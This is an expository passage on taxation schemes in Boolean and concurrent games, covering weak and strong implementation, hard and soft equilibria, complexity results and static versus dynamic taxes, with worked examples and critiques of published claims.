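A taxation scheme weakly implements an objective if the taxed game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which the objective is true. This gives the principal a stable outcome that it likes, but doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it, because they might end up in another equilibrium in which the objective is false. Eliminating such equilibria is a separate problem.

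### Why enormous taxes are not enough

One plan is to pick any outcome in which the objective is true and heavily tax every departure from it. Each player pays no tax on the values its variables have in that outcome, and a tax of k on any other value. Trade-off agents would all comply if k were large enough.

With lexicographic agents, the plan can fail even in a small game. Player 1 controls the only variable, p, and wants p to be true. Player 2 controls nothing and is satisfied whatever happens. All actions are free, and the principal wants p to be false. Under the plan, player 1 pays k if it sets p true and nothing if it sets p false. But player 1 can reach its goal only by setting p true, so it does so however large k is, and no tax can weakly implement the principal's objective.

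The plan works if some outcome satisfies the objective and every player's goal at once. A player could want to leave such an outcome only to save money, and a tax can remove that incentive.

### The exact condition

Wooldridge and colleagues prove that the principal can weakly implement an objective exactly when there is an outcome such that

- the objective is true in it;
- no player that misses its goal there could reach it by changing only its own variables.

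To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that some tax implements the objective. The taxed game then has an equilibrium in which the objective is true. If a player missed its goal in that equilibrium but could reach it by changing only its own action, the change would raise its utility from at most 0 to at least 1, and the outcome would not be an equilibrium. So there is no such player.

The condition is sufficient because taxes can make any outcome that meets it an equilibrium. Let k_i be the cost of player i's most expensive combination of choices, before tax. Suppose player i pays no tax for the values its variables have in this outcome, and 1 + k_i for each opposite value. If the player changes any of its variables, its tax rises by at least 1 + k_i and its costs fall by at most k_i, so its total expense rises by at least 1. A player that already reaches its goal therefore gains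 nothing by changing. A player that misses its goal can't reach it by changing its own variables, so it would also just pay more. The outcome is therefore an equilibrium.

These taxes are the same as in the naive plan, except that the sum is moderate rather than very large. That plan was flawed because it started from any outcome that satisfied the objective, including outcomes that some player would leave however high the tax.

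In the earlier game, player 1 controls p and wants q, while player 2 controls q and r and wants "q or r". Player 1 has no influence on q, so it can never go from missing its goal to reaching it. Player 2 can do so in the two outcomes where q and r are both false, so those two outcomes fail the condition and the other six meet it. The principal can therefore use taxes to produce, for example, the outcome where p and r are true and q is false.

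### Taxes select among equilibria that the goals allow

The condition does not involve costs or taxes. Its second part is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in the cost-free game, where players care only about their goals. So every equilibrium of a taxed game is also an equilibrium of the cost-free game, and the principal can choose taxes that make any one of the cost-free equilibria an equilibrium of the taxed game.

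The game's own costs may rule out some of the equilibria that would exist without costs, but taxes can restore them. If the principal picks a large number K and sets the tax on each value of each variable to K minus the cost of that value, all of a player's choices become equally expensive. Players then choose based only on their goals, so all the cost-free equilibria return.

Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge (2017), in *Characterising the Manipulability of Boolean Games*, let each player's tax depend on the whole outcome, so the charge for an action can vary with what the others do. The principal can then give a player any ranking of outcomes that puts the player's goal first, which is not generally possible with a fixed charge on each variable. But because the goal still comes first, the same limit applies. Harrenstein and colleagues find that an outcome is an equilibrium under some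 cost function exactly when it is an equilibrium of the cost-free game, and they call such outcomes initial equilibria. The extra flexibility makes no difference for weak implementation, because the simpler taxes can already support any single initial equilibrium.

Hyland proves that the equilibria also stay within the cost-free set in games with infinitely many rounds, and in games where the principal sees only some of the variables and pays rewards instead of charging taxes.

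### Steering a player that cannot win

A player that cannot reach its goal is the easiest to steer. In another example from Wooldridge and colleagues, player 1 controls p and wants p to be true. Player 2 controls q and wants p and q both to be false. Setting q true costs 1, and everything else is free. The principal wants p and q both to be true, the opposite of what player 2 wants.

Player 1 sets p true whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then can't achieve its goal, so it minimizes its cost by setting q false, which is free. Setting q true costs 1. If the principal taxes setting q false by any amount above 1, such as 10, player 2 will set q true, as the principal wants.

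The tax works only because p is true, so player 2 cannot reach its goal. If p were false, player 2 could reach its goal by setting q false, and it would pay the tax of 10 to do so. Whether a tax on an action changes a player's choice can therefore depend on what another player does.

### Games that never settle

In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. In the Boolean game version, player 1 controls p and wants p and q to be equal, while player 2 controls q and wants them to differ. In each of the four outcomes, the losing player could win by turning its coin over. It would do so whatever the tax, because it puts its goal first, so the game has no equilibrium under any tax.

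The principal therefore can't weakly implement even an objective that is always true, such as "p or not p", because there is no equilibrium in which it could hold. Wooldridge and colleagues use such an objective to define the stabilization problem, which is to decide whether some tax would give a game at least one equilibrium.

The difficulty would disappear if players could choose at random. Ianovski points out that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and in Matching Pennies both players can toss their coins. But a player that randomizes has to compare gambles, and that comparison depends on how much better success is than failure. The utilities in the taxation model only rank outcomes, so someone would have to add that information before studying how taxes affect players who randomize.

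An unstable pair of players can also block unrelated objectives. Wooldridge and colleagues describe a game with four players. Players 1 and 2 each control the variable that the other wants to be true, so each can easily satisfy the other's goal. Players 3 and 4 play Matching Pennies with their own variables. The principal can't weakly implement the objective "players 1 and 2 both reach their goals", because the game as a whole has no equilibrium. This seems to be more a weakness of the definition than a limit on taxes. A small tax on not helping each other would lead players 1 and 2 to reach their goals, even if players 3 and 4 kept changing their choices.

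Such cases can't arise when a group's goals depend only on variables its members control, the members can all reach their goals together, and no outsider's goal is compatible with all of theirs. The principal can then weakly implement the group's goals together. Outsiders can't prevent the group from reaching its goals, and once it has, they can't reach their own, so a tax can keep them from changing their actions.

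#### A tax that creates stability

Sometimes a third player controls something that affects the dispute, and a tax on that player can end it. In this example, also from Wooldridge and colleagues, three players control one variable each:

- player 1 controls p and is satisfied whatever happens;
- player 2 controls q and wants q and r to be equal, but is also satisfied if q is true and p is false;
- player 3 controls r and wants q and r to differ, but is also satisfied if r is true and p is false.

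Setting p false costs 1, and no other action has a cost. Without a tax, player 1 sets p true to avoid this cost. Players 2 and 3 then play Matching Pennies, so the game has no equilibrium.

With a tax of 10 on setting p true, player 1 pays the 1 and sets p false. Players 2 and 3 now each have a second way of reaching their goals, and the four combinations of q and r look like this:

| q | r | Player 2 | Player 3 | Equilibrium? |
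|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | reaches its goal | reaches its goal | yes |
| true | false | reaches its goal | reaches its goal | yes |
| false | true | misses it, but could set q true | reaches its goal | no |
| false | false | reaches its goal | misses it, but could set r true | no |

The taxed game has two equilibria, both with p false and q true. Wooldridge and colleagues are right that the tax stabilizes the game, but they name the wrong outcome as the equilibrium, the one with all three variables false. That outcome is not an equilibrium because player 3 would set r true.

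The cost-free game already had the two equilibria, and the cost of 1 removed them. Any tax above 1 on setting p true restores them. Player 1 bears the cost of settling a dispute in which it has no interest.

### Testing an objective

Wooldridge and colleagues also write the condition as a single formula. Let Υ be the objective, γ_i the goal of player i and Φ_i the variables that player i controls. The principal can weakly implement Υ exactly when some assignment of values to the variables makes this formula true:

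Υ ∧ ⋀_i ((∃Φ_i · γ_i) → γ_i)

∃Φ_i · γ_i means that player i could make its goal true by choosing its own variables, with everyone else's choices fixed. The whole formula therefore means that the objective is true and every player that could reach its goal does. Formulas that apply "there is" and "for all" to true-or-false variables are called quantified Boolean formulas, and a principal can give them to existing solvers.

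In one example game, players 1, 2 and 3 control the true-or-false variables a, b and c respectively. Player 1 wants at least one of a and b to be true. Player 2 wants a to be true if b and c are equal, and false if they differ. Player 3 wants b and c to be equal and a to be the opposite. The table covers all eight outcomes.

| a | b | c | Players that reach their goals | Players that miss but could reach their goals alone |
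|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 1 and 2 | none |
| true | true | false | 1 | 2 |
| true | false | true | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| true | false | false | 1, 2 and 3 | none |
| false | true | true | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| false | true | false | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| false | false | true | 2 | 1 |
| false | false | false | none | 1 and 2 |

Two outcomes pass, one where all three variables are true and one where only *a* is true. The principal can weakly implement any objective that is true in at least one of them. No tax can make the variable *a* false.

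Wooldridge and colleagues leave this example for the reader to verify, but their printed answer is wrong. They say the outcomes that pass are those in which c is false and exactly one of a and b is true. That includes the outcome with only b true, which player 3 would leave, and omits the outcome in which all three are true.

#### How hard the test is

A table works for three variables, but 60 variables have more than a billion billion outcomes. Checking even one outcome can take a long time, because a player with 30 variables has about a billion alternative choices. Wooldridge and colleagues prove that weak implementation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" For weak implementation, x is an outcome and y is a change a player might make. Computer scientists believe the hardest problems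 of this kind are harder than those in the class NP, where a correct guess at x is quick to confirm.

Deciding whether a cost-free game has any equilibrium is already Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so taxes are not the source of the difficulty. Hyland shows that the principal's problem does not move to a harder class when the principal sees only some of the variables. Random choices do make a difference, since Ianovski proves that for two players without costs or taxes, deciding whether some mixed equilibrium satisfies a given formula is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which checking a guess may take exponential time.

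The problem becomes easier, though still NP-complete, if every goal is in disjunctive normal form. Such a goal is a list of alternatives, each of which requires certain variables to be true and others to be false. Player 3's goal in the last example has this form. A player can reach such a goal if at least one alternative does not contradict itself or the other players' choices, so a guessed outcome can be checked quickly. Any goal can be written in this form, but the list may be exponentially longer than the original formula.

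### How much tax is enough

Taxes that implement an objective can be small because they only have to outweigh cost savings, not goals. If all actions cost the same, any positive charge on every unwanted value is enough, even 0.01.

When costs differ, Wooldridge and colleagues first equalize them. Let t* be the highest total cost that any player could incur before tax. The principal taxes each value of each variable by t* minus its cost, which makes all values equally costly, and then adds a small amount ε to the unwanted ones. No single charge exceeds t* + ε. If any taxes, however large, can implement an objective, then these taxes can do so for some choice of outcome.

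In the example of the player that cannot win, t* is 1. With ε = 0.01, the tax on setting q false is 1.01, compared with the 10 the principal charged before. But under this scheme player 1 also pays a tax of 1 for setting p true, which the principal wants and player 1 would do anyway.

Another proof in the same paper gives a cheaper method. The principal leaves the wanted values untaxed and taxes each opposite value by a small amount, plus the difference in cost if the opposite value is cheaper. In the example, the taxes are 1.01 on setting q false and 0.01 on setting p false. Both players then do what the principal wants and pay no tax, though player 2 still bears the cost of 1 for setting q true.

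### Does every goal have a price?

The impossibility results all depend on the assumption that no tax can outweigh a goal. Most goals are less extreme than staying alive, the example Endriss and colleagues first used to defend the assumption, which they called "rather morbid and slightly tongue in cheek".

When risk is involved, it is doubtful that people put even survival strictly ahead of money. People who take dangerous jobs for higher pay accept a slightly greater chance of dying. An agent that put survival strictly first would give up any amount of money to make that chance even slightly smaller. This issue doesn't arise in Boolean games because each combination of choices leads to one certain outcome.

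Some agents also can't afford the tax, although the model sets no limit on what a player can spend. A robot with a budget of 100 can't take a route taxed at 101, however much it values arriving, so the tax works as a ban for that robot.

The impossibility in the first game depends on the assumption that agents put their goals first. If player 1 instead valued its goal at 50, a tax of 51 on setting p true would make it give up the goal, and the principal would get the outcome that was impossible before.

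Taxes can also produce a stable outcome in Matching Pennies if winning has a finite value. Suppose player 2, who wants the coins to differ, values winning at 50. With a tax of 51 on showing tails, player 2 shows heads even if that means losing. Player 1 then shows heads too and wins, and neither wants to change. In general, if every agent puts a finite value on its goal and taxes are unlimited, the naive plan works for any objective that is true in at least one outcome.

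In practice, there is usually a limit to what the principal can charge. If the difference between the most and the least that a player could spend, taxes included, is smaller than the value of its goal, the player ranks all outcomes exactly as a lexicographic agent would. For example, if the goal is worth 50, actions are free and the principal can charge the player at most 20, the player will never give up its goal. The assumption that agents put their goals first may therefore be reasonable even for an agent that would give up its goal to avoid a large enough tax, as long as the principal can't charge that much.

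The positive half of the theory doesn't depend on agents putting their goals first. The taxes in the proof make each player's values in the chosen outcome strictly its cheapest choice, so a trade-off agent would pay more if it changed anything. If it reaches its goal in that outcome, a change might also lose the goal, and if it misses its goal, it can't reach it alone. The outcome is therefore an equilibrium however much agents value their goals, and a principal that doesn't know which kind of agent it faces can use the same taxes for both.

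In the earlier game, the tax of 11 on setting r true could fail with a trade-off agent because giving up was still free. The taxes in the proof apply to every departure from the chosen outcome, including giving up.

A principal that wrongly treats trade-off agents as lexicographic will therefore still choose only outcomes that its taxes support, but it will dismiss objectives that a higher tax would have achieved. Hyland assumes lexicographic agents in two chapters of his thesis but drops the assumption in a third. In that chapter, the agents' goals are formulas that an outcome can satisfy to different degrees, so one formula can cover both a requirement and a cost.

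## Can taxes remove every bad equilibrium?

Weak implementation can leave bad equilibria in place, so Wooldridge and colleagues also define a stricter standard. A taxation scheme strongly implements an objective if the taxed game has at least one Nash equilibrium and the objective is true in every equilibrium. Without the first condition, a game with no equilibria would meet the standard for any objective.

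In the game with two players and three variables, the tax of 11 that made player 2 set q true already meets this requirement. The two remaining equilibria differ only in player 1's variable p, and q is true in both.

### Two robots in a corridor

Wooldridge and colleagues also give an example where no tax removes every bad equilibrium. Player 1 controls p, player 2 controls q, and both want p and q to be equal. All actions are free, and the principal wants both variables to be true. The players could be two robots that meet in a corridor, where "true" means keeping right and "false" means keeping left. They pass each other safely if both keep right or both keep left, and the principal wants them to keep right.

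Without any tax, it is an equilibrium for both robots to keep right, so the principal can weakly implement its objective by doing nothing. But it is also an equilibrium for both to keep left, and no tax can change that. A robot that moved to the right on its own would crash into the other and miss its goal, so it keeps left and pays any tax on doing so.

The robots are stuck because they would have to switch sides together, and each decides alone. If a single controller ran both robots, a tax of 1 on keeping left would be enough, since the controller could move both at once without missing the goal. *Hard and Soft Equilibria in Boolean Games* (Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge, 2014) shows that mergers of this kind can remove equilibria that no tax can. Payments between the players don't help here because, like taxes, they change only costs.

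### Hard and soft equilibria

Harrenstein and colleagues classify the equilibria of the cost-free game, called initial equilibria, by whether taxes can remove them. An initial equilibrium is hard if it remains an equilibrium under all possible costs, and soft if some costs remove it.

Whether an equilibrium is hard does not depend on costs. An outcome is a hard equilibrium if and only if every player that controls any variables reaches its goal there and would miss it with any other choice. If a player has another choice that doesn't change whether it reaches its goal, the principal can make that choice cheaper than the current one, and the player will switch. An initial equilibrium is therefore always soft if some player that controls variables misses its goal.

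In the earlier game where three players control *a*, *b* and *c*, there are two initial equilibria, a hard one where only *a* is true and a soft one where all three variables are true. The second is soft because player 3 misses its goal there and can't reach it. A tax of 1 on setting *c* true makes player 3 set *c* false, and player 2 then wants to change its own variable. Only the hard equilibrium remains, so a principal that wants *b* to be false can strongly implement that, but one that wants *b* to be true can only weakly implement it.

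Harrenstein and colleagues regard their test as good news for two reasons. First, hard equilibria should be rare because the condition is so strict. If a player controls ten variables, exactly one of its 1,024 combinations must achieve its goal, given what the others do. Second, when a hard equilibrium exists, its players achieve their goals, so there is less reason to remove it.

The second reason is weaker than the first. The robots on the left both reach their goals, but the principal does not get what it wants. The condition also leaves out players that control no variables. Like Pigou's neighbours, a pedestrian who needs the left side of the corridor clear has a goal but no actions to choose from, and can miss that goal in a hard equilibrium.

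Hard equilibria are rare, but a principal may also be unable to remove several soft equilibria together. Suppose the first robot has a lamp that it can switch on or off and that affects nobody's goal. Both robots keeping left with the lamp on is now a soft equilibrium, because a tax on having the lamp on makes the first robot switch it off. Both keeping left with the lamp off is also soft, because a tax on having it off makes the robot switch it on. No tax removes both equilibria, because the first robot chooses whichever lamp setting is taxed less, and both robots still keep left. A principal therefore has to ask which sets of equilibria it can remove together.

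### A test with one untaxed outcome

Wooldridge and colleagues answer part of this question with a test for a simple kind of tax. The principal picks a target outcome and charges each player 1 for every variable the player sets differently from the target. The test ignores the game's own costs, which the principal can first even out with other taxes.

Such a tax strongly implements the objective exactly when

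- in every initial equilibrium where the objective is false, some player can move closer to the target without losing its goal;
- in at least one initial equilibrium where the objective is true, no player can.

"Closer" means that fewer of the player's variables differ from the target. The target must draw players away from the bad equilibria but keep one good equilibrium intact. The target doesn't have to be an equilibrium itself, because a player will pay the charge for departing from it if that is necessary to achieve its goal.

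In the game where player 2 wants "q or r" and the principal wants q, the target could set p and q to true and r to false. In the bad equilibria, q is false and r is true, so player 2 pays a tax of 2. It can switch both variables, still reach its goal and pay nothing, so these outcomes are no longer equilibria. The target itself is a good equilibrium.

An objective can fail the test even though another tax would strongly implement it. Suppose player 1 controls b and c, player 2 controls q, and both want q to be true exactly when b and c differ. The principal wants b to be true. The initial equilibria are the four outcomes in which the players reach their goal, and b is true in two of them. A tax of 1 on setting b to false removes the two in which b is false, because player 1 can avoid the tax and still reach its goal by switching both b and c.

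But the test also requires a charge on one value of c. If the charge is on c false, having only b true costs player 1 as much as having only c true. If it is on c true, having both true costs as much as having both false. Either way, one bad equilibrium survives. (Charging b true would push player 1 in the wrong direction.) The test can confirm that an objective is achievable, but not that it is unachievable.

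### How hard is strong implementation?

Wooldridge and colleagues state that strong implementation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and so no harder than weak implementation, but their proof does not establish this. In it, they ask whether there are a tax and a good equilibrium such that every other outcome either satisfies the objective or is not an equilibrium. An outcome fails to be an equilibrium only if there is a player with a better choice, so the full question has the form "there is, for every, there is". Questions of this form belong to Σ₃ᵖ, one level above the "there is, for every" questions of Σ₂ᵖ. The proof therefore shows only that strong implementation is in Σ₃ᵖ.

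Later work fits the higher bound. In *Principal-Agent Boolean Games*, Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge consider a principal that sees the values of some variables and asks whether every equilibrium consistent with those values satisfies a formula. This problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete even with no tax to choose, so it is as hard as any question of the form "for every x, is there a y?" Strong implementation also asks whether some tax makes the answer to such a question yes.

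*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (2021) gives exact complexity results for a model in which players act over many rounds and have numerical payoffs instead of logical goals. In this model, strong implementation is PSPACE-complete if the objective is a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the objective belongs to a simpler class of formulas called GR(1). Neither result carries over directly to Boolean games.

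A short construction shows that the original claim is very probably false. Take any question of the form "for every x, is there a y that makes the formula φ true?", where x and y are lists of true-or-false values. Turn it into a game with five players:

- Players 1 and 2 each choose an x and the position of a switch, and both want their choices to agree. The principal wants the switches on.
- Player 3 chooses y. It is content if player 1's switch is on, and otherwise wants φ to be true for player 1's x.
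- Players 4 and 5 play Matching Pennies if player 1's switch is off and φ is true. Otherwise they are content.

There is always an equilibrium with the switches on. If they are off and some y makes φ true, player 3 chooses such a y, and there is no equilibrium because player 4 or player 5 can always gain by changing its action. If some x has no such y, there is an equilibrium with the switches off, and no tax on actions can remove every equilibrium of this kind. The principal can therefore strongly implement its objective exactly when the answer to the original question is yes. So strong implementation is at least as hard as every problem in Π₂ᵖ, and computer scientists believe the hardest of those lie outside Σ₂ᵖ.

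### Removing two equilibria can create a third

In the robot example, removing one bad equilibrium brings back another that is just as bad. The replacement can also be worse for every player, as the 2017 paper by Harrenstein and colleagues shows with a game for three players. Player 1 controls p, player 2 controls q and player 3 controls r. Their goals can be written like this:

- player 1 wants q to be false and p and r to differ;
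- player 2 wants p to be true and q and r to be equal;
- player 3 wants r to be false if p is true and q is false, and true otherwise.

Each player's cost depends on the whole outcome. The table shows the four initial equilibria. The other four outcomes are never equilibria, because in each of them some player misses its goal but could reach it by changing only its own action.

| True variables | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Equilibrium before the tax? | Equilibrium after the tax? |
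|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only p | reaches goal, cost 0 | reaches goal, cost 0 | reaches goal, cost 0 | yes | yes |
| p, q and r | misses, cost 0 | reaches goal, cost 3 | reaches goal, cost 1 | yes | no |
| only r | reaches goal, cost 5 | misses, cost 0 | reaches goal, cost 1 | yes | no |
| q and r | misses, cost 1 | misses, cost 1 | reaches goal, cost 2 | no | yes |

The first outcome is a hard equilibrium and ideal for everyone. The second and third are equilibria too, and every player likes them less. The principal would like to remove both.

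When p, q and r are all true, player 1 misses its goal whatever it does, so it leaves p true, which costs nothing, rather than setting it false, which costs 1. Taxing player 1 by 2 whenever p and q are both true makes it set p false. When only r is true, player 2 is in a similar position, and taxing it by 2 whenever p and q are both false makes it set q true.

Both changes lead to the outcome where q and r are true. The tax removes the reason players 1 and 2 each had to leave that outcome, so it becomes an equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 both miss their goals there and player 3's cost is 2, so all three are worse off than in either equilibrium the principal removed.

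Different tax amounts would not help, because at least one of the three bad outcomes is an equilibrium under every tax. To remove the second outcome in the table, the principal must make player 1 prefer the last outcome, and to remove the third, it must make player 2 prefer the last outcome. If it does both, neither player has a reason to leave the last outcome, and player 3 stays because it would otherwise miss its goal, so the last outcome is an equilibrium.

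The principal can still choose which bad equilibrium remains. If it taxes only player 2, that player leaves the outcome where only r is true. Player 1 then sets p true to save 1, and play stops where all three variables are true. This leaves one bad equilibrium instead of two, and players 2 and 3 reach their goals in it. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how one ranks sets of equilibria, which Harrenstein and colleagues leave open.

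### When taxes can eliminate a whole set

Harrenstein and colleagues worked out exactly which sets of outcomes a principal can eliminate by taxing whole outcomes. A set is eliminated if the taxed game has no equilibrium in it.

Their result depends on a distinction between two kinds of change. No tax can make a player willing to switch from a choice that reaches its goal to one that misses it. All other changes by a single player are "safe" here (Harrenstein and colleagues call them initial deviations), and the right costs can make a player willing to make any of them.

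A dominating set is a non-empty set of outcomes that no safe change leads out of. A hard equilibrium is a dominating set with one member. The three bad outcomes in the table also form a dominating set. Players 1 and 2 can move safely between them, but a player whose change leads out of the set no longer achieves its goal.

If a principal wants a dominating set to contain no equilibrium, then at each outcome in the set, some player must gain by moving to another outcome in the set. Since there are finitely many outcomes, these moves eventually return to one already visited, forming a deviation cycle. The cycle must involve at least two players, because a single player that gained at every step would end up preferring an outcome to itself.

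The main theorem is that this requirement is also sufficient. An outcome-based tax can eliminate a set exactly when every dominating set inside it contains a cycle of safe changes that involves at least two players. The three bad outcomes contain no cycle because they lie on a line, with player 1 moving between the first two and player 2 between the last two. The robots with one lamp can cycle between light and dark, but only the first robot makes those changes.

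#### The layered tax

The proof constructs the taxes, again with the game's own costs evened out. Suppose first that the set contains no dominating set. The principal sorts its outcomes into layers. Layer 1 contains the outcomes from which some player can safely leave the set. Layer 2 contains the remaining outcomes from which some player can safely reach layer 1, and so on. Every outcome in the set belongs to some layer, because any left over would form a dominating set. In each outcome, every player pays a tax equal to the layer's number, and outcomes outside the set are free. From any outcome in the set, some player can then make a safe change that lowers its tax, so no outcome in the set is an equilibrium.

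In the three-player game, suppose the principal accepts the outcome where all variables are true and wants to eliminate the two bad outcomes. When only q and r are true, player 1 can safely leave that outcome by setting p true, so it is in layer 1 and everyone pays a tax of 1. When only r is true, player 2 can safely reach layer 1, so everyone pays 2. Player 2 then sets q true to save 1, and player 1 sets p true to save another 1.

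If the set contains a dominating set with a suitable cycle, the principal sets taxes that make every step of the cycle profitable for the player who takes it. For example, in a cycle of four outcomes where players 1 and 2 alternate moves, player 1's tax can be 3, 2, 1 and 0 in order. Player 1 then saves 1 on each of its moves, and its tax rises from 0 back to 3 on one of player 2's moves. Player 2's tax follows the same pattern but rises on one of player 1's moves. Layered taxes then lead players from the rest of the dominating set into the cycle.

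#### From eliminating to inducing

Harrenstein and colleagues call a set of outcomes inducible if some tax makes its members exactly the game's equilibria. A set is inducible when all its members are initial equilibria and the principal can eliminate everything else.

With taxes on outcomes, the principal can therefore strongly implement its objective exactly when the objective is true in at least one initial equilibrium and the principal can eliminate every outcome that is not such an equilibrium. It may as well keep all of these equilibria, because keeping more of them leaves fewer outcomes to eliminate. The 2017 paper left open how hard it is to decide whether a given set of outcomes can be eliminated.

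### Taxes on actions against taxes on outcomes

The theorem does not hold for the simpler taxes of Wooldridge and colleagues, where a player's tax depends only on its own actions. The two kinds of tax are equally powerful for removing a single equilibrium, since Harrenstein and colleagues showed in 2014 that any equilibrium that no tax on actions can remove is hard. The two kinds differ when the principal wants to remove several equilibria at once.

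Suppose two players each show heads or tails and are satisfied with any outcome. If player 1 pays 1 when the coins differ and player 2 pays 1 when they match, the game becomes Matching Pennies, which has no equilibrium. A tax on actions can't remove every equilibrium here, because it gives each player a cheapest side to show whatever the other does, and it is an equilibrium for both to show theirs.

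(In other games, charges on actions can remove all equilibria, as the cost of setting p false did in the earlier game that a tax stabilized.)

Taxes on actions are weaker because they discourage the same actions in every situation. In an example from the 2017 paper, player 1 controls the variables p and q, and two other players control r and s. Setting p true costs 2, and setting any other variable true costs 1. Four outcomes are acceptable, and the principal wants to eliminate the rest.

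One of the unwanted equilibria has all four variables false. An outcome-based tax of 2 on player 1 in that outcome removes it. With a tax on actions, the principal has to tax setting q false by over 1 more than setting q true, to outweigh player 1's cost of setting q true. But player 1 then prefers q true in other situations too, and the outcome with all four variables true, also unwanted, becomes an equilibrium.

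Harrenstein and colleagues then swap player 1's and the others' goals between two of the rows in the payoff table. The safe changes form the same pattern, with the outcomes in different places, but now the principal can eliminate the corresponding set with no taxes at all. So although the theorem for outcomes depends only on the pattern of safe changes, a rule for taxes on actions must also depend on which variables each change involves. Harrenstein and colleagues did not find such a rule.

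Taxes on outcomes are more powerful than taxes on actions, but they are harder to use. With 20 variables and two players, a tax on actions consists of 40 numbers, while a tax on outcomes may need more than two million. The principal also has to know what everyone did before it can tax anyone, and a player can't work out its own tax without predicting what the others will do.

### Eliminated equilibria can still trap the players

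Taxes on outcomes can even solve the robots' problem, at least in theory. The scheme gives each robot a lamp that affects neither robot's goal. When both robots keep left, the first pays 1 if exactly one lamp is on, and the second pays 1 if both lamps are on or both are off. In all other cases there is no tax.

No outcome with both robots on the left is now an equilibrium, because one of them would always do better by switching its lamp. Outcomes with the robots on different sides are not equilibria either. The only remaining equilibria have both robots on the right, so the tax strongly implements the principal's objective.

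But robots that already keep left will stay there, because a robot that changed sides alone would crash. Each keeps switching its lamp in response to the other. The same is true of any dominating set that a principal eliminates. The tax prevents the players from settling on one outcome in the set, but it gives none of them a reason to leave the set.

How much this matters depends on how the players reach an equilibrium. The tax may help if they work out a stable plan before they start, since every stable plan has them keep right. If they start from an existing habit and adjust one at a time, the tax changes only the lamps. A Boolean game is played once and doesn't describe this process. Hyland and colleagues apply the idea of safe changes to games with many rounds, where agents choose whole strategies over time.

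A different solution concept, the preparation set, does detect the trap. Harrenstein, Turrini and Wooldridge use it in place of single equilibria in *Hard and Soft Preparation Sets in Boolean Games*, taking the idea from the game theorist Mark Voorneveld. A preparation set is a non-empty set of outcomes such that, from any outcome in it, every player has at least one best response that stays in the set. A Nash equilibrium is a preparation set with one member. The set of all outcomes is always a preparation set, so even Matching Pennies has one.

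A preparation set is hard if it remains one under all possible costs. This is the case when two conditions hold for every outcome in the set and every player:

- any choice that reaches the player's goal stays in the set;
- if no choice reaches the player's goal, all its choices stay in the set.

Every dominating set meets these conditions. Some other sets do too, because a player may miss its goal at an outcome in a hard preparation set as long as it can reach the goal without leaving the set.

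Harrenstein and colleagues also show that one tax is enough to test a set for hardness. The principal charges every player 1 at each outcome in the set and nothing elsewhere, with no other costs. If the set is still a preparation set, no tax can break it. The four outcomes in which both robots keep left, whatever the positions of the lamps, pass this test. Each robot could avoid the charge by moving to the right but would then crash, so it pays 1 and keeps left.

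## What changes when agents act over and over?

A Boolean game ends after each player makes one choice, but cars, robots and factories keep acting, and what they do now affects what they can do later. Agents can therefore act against the principal's wishes a few times and then behave well forever. The principal can now also base taxes on what has already happened.

### Games that never end

Hyland and colleagues model such situations as concurrent games. The game is always in one of finitely many states, such as the positions of two robots on a grid. In each round, all agents choose an action at the same time. The state and the actions together determine what each agent pays and which state comes next. Play never stops, and the sequence of states and actions is called a run.

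Agents' goals are formulas of linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. Hyland gives the example of a self-driving car at a junction, which should always avoid collisions and eventually reach its destination. "Always" means in every round from now on, and "eventually" means in at least one of them. The two can also be combined. If somebody must always eventually empty a bin, the collections must never stop, though any one of them can be late.

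The car should also travel cheaply. Adding up costs doesn't work when play never ends, because the total usually grows without limit. Agents therefore compare average costs:

C(ρ) = the limit, as t grows, of (cost in round 1 + … + cost in round t) / t,

where ρ is the run. Suppose an agent pays 100 in the first round and then alternates between 2 and 0. Its average is about 1.1 after 1,000 rounds and 1.0001 after a million, and the limit is 1. The initial 100 makes no difference in the end.

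As in Boolean games, agents put their goals first and use costs only to break ties. A strategy is a finite-memory machine that picks an action, then updates its memory based on what everyone did. Because the game and all the memories together have finitely many states, every run eventually enters a loop. The run's average cost is the average over that loop.

### Taxes with and without a memory

A static tax fixes each agent's charge for every combination of actions in every state, like a bridge toll that is the same every day. A dynamic tax can charge different amounts for the same actions in the same state, depending on what has happened so far, much as a car insurance premium rises after an accident.

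Hyland and colleagues describe a dynamic tax as a finite-state machine, much like a strategy. It has

- a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting point;
- a table of charges for each memory state, which applies in the current round;
- a rule that picks the next memory state from the current one and the actions the agents have just taken.

In the main example, two robots move around a grid with apples and a basket. Each robot's only goal is never to crash into the other, and all actions are free. The principal wants them to pick apples and deliver them to the basket, but the robots have no reason to do so. Standing still forever is one equilibrium, and there are infinitely many others.

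A static tax could charge each robot 1 in every round except when it delivers an apple. A robot that stands still then pays 1 per round, while one that delivers an apple every six rounds pays an average of 5/6 per round. If the principal wants only one delivery, a dynamic tax could charge both robots 1 per round until the first apple arrives and nothing after that.

The difference between static and dynamic taxes depends partly on how the designer describes the game. If the state of the grid already recorded whether an apple had arrived, a static tax could also stop after the first delivery. In general, adding the tax machine's memory to the states of the game turns a dynamic tax into a static one. A dynamic tax is useful when the game's states leave out past events that the principal needs to set the tax.

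### One good equilibrium

Dynamic taxes give a principal no advantage over static ones in weak implementation, where the objective only has to hold in at least one equilibrium. As in Boolean games, this is possible exactly when the objective holds in some equilibrium of the cost-free game, and a static tax that equalizes all costs is then enough.

Hyland and colleagues prove that deciding this is 2EXPTIME-complete. Worst-case running time can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem, which is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. Deciding whether the cost-free game has any equilibrium is just as hard, so the difficulty comes from finding equilibria in endless games, not from the taxes. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) notes that checking a temporal formula is only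 PSPACE-complete without the added requirement of checking whether the agents' behavior is an equilibrium.

### A game that only a dynamic tax can fix

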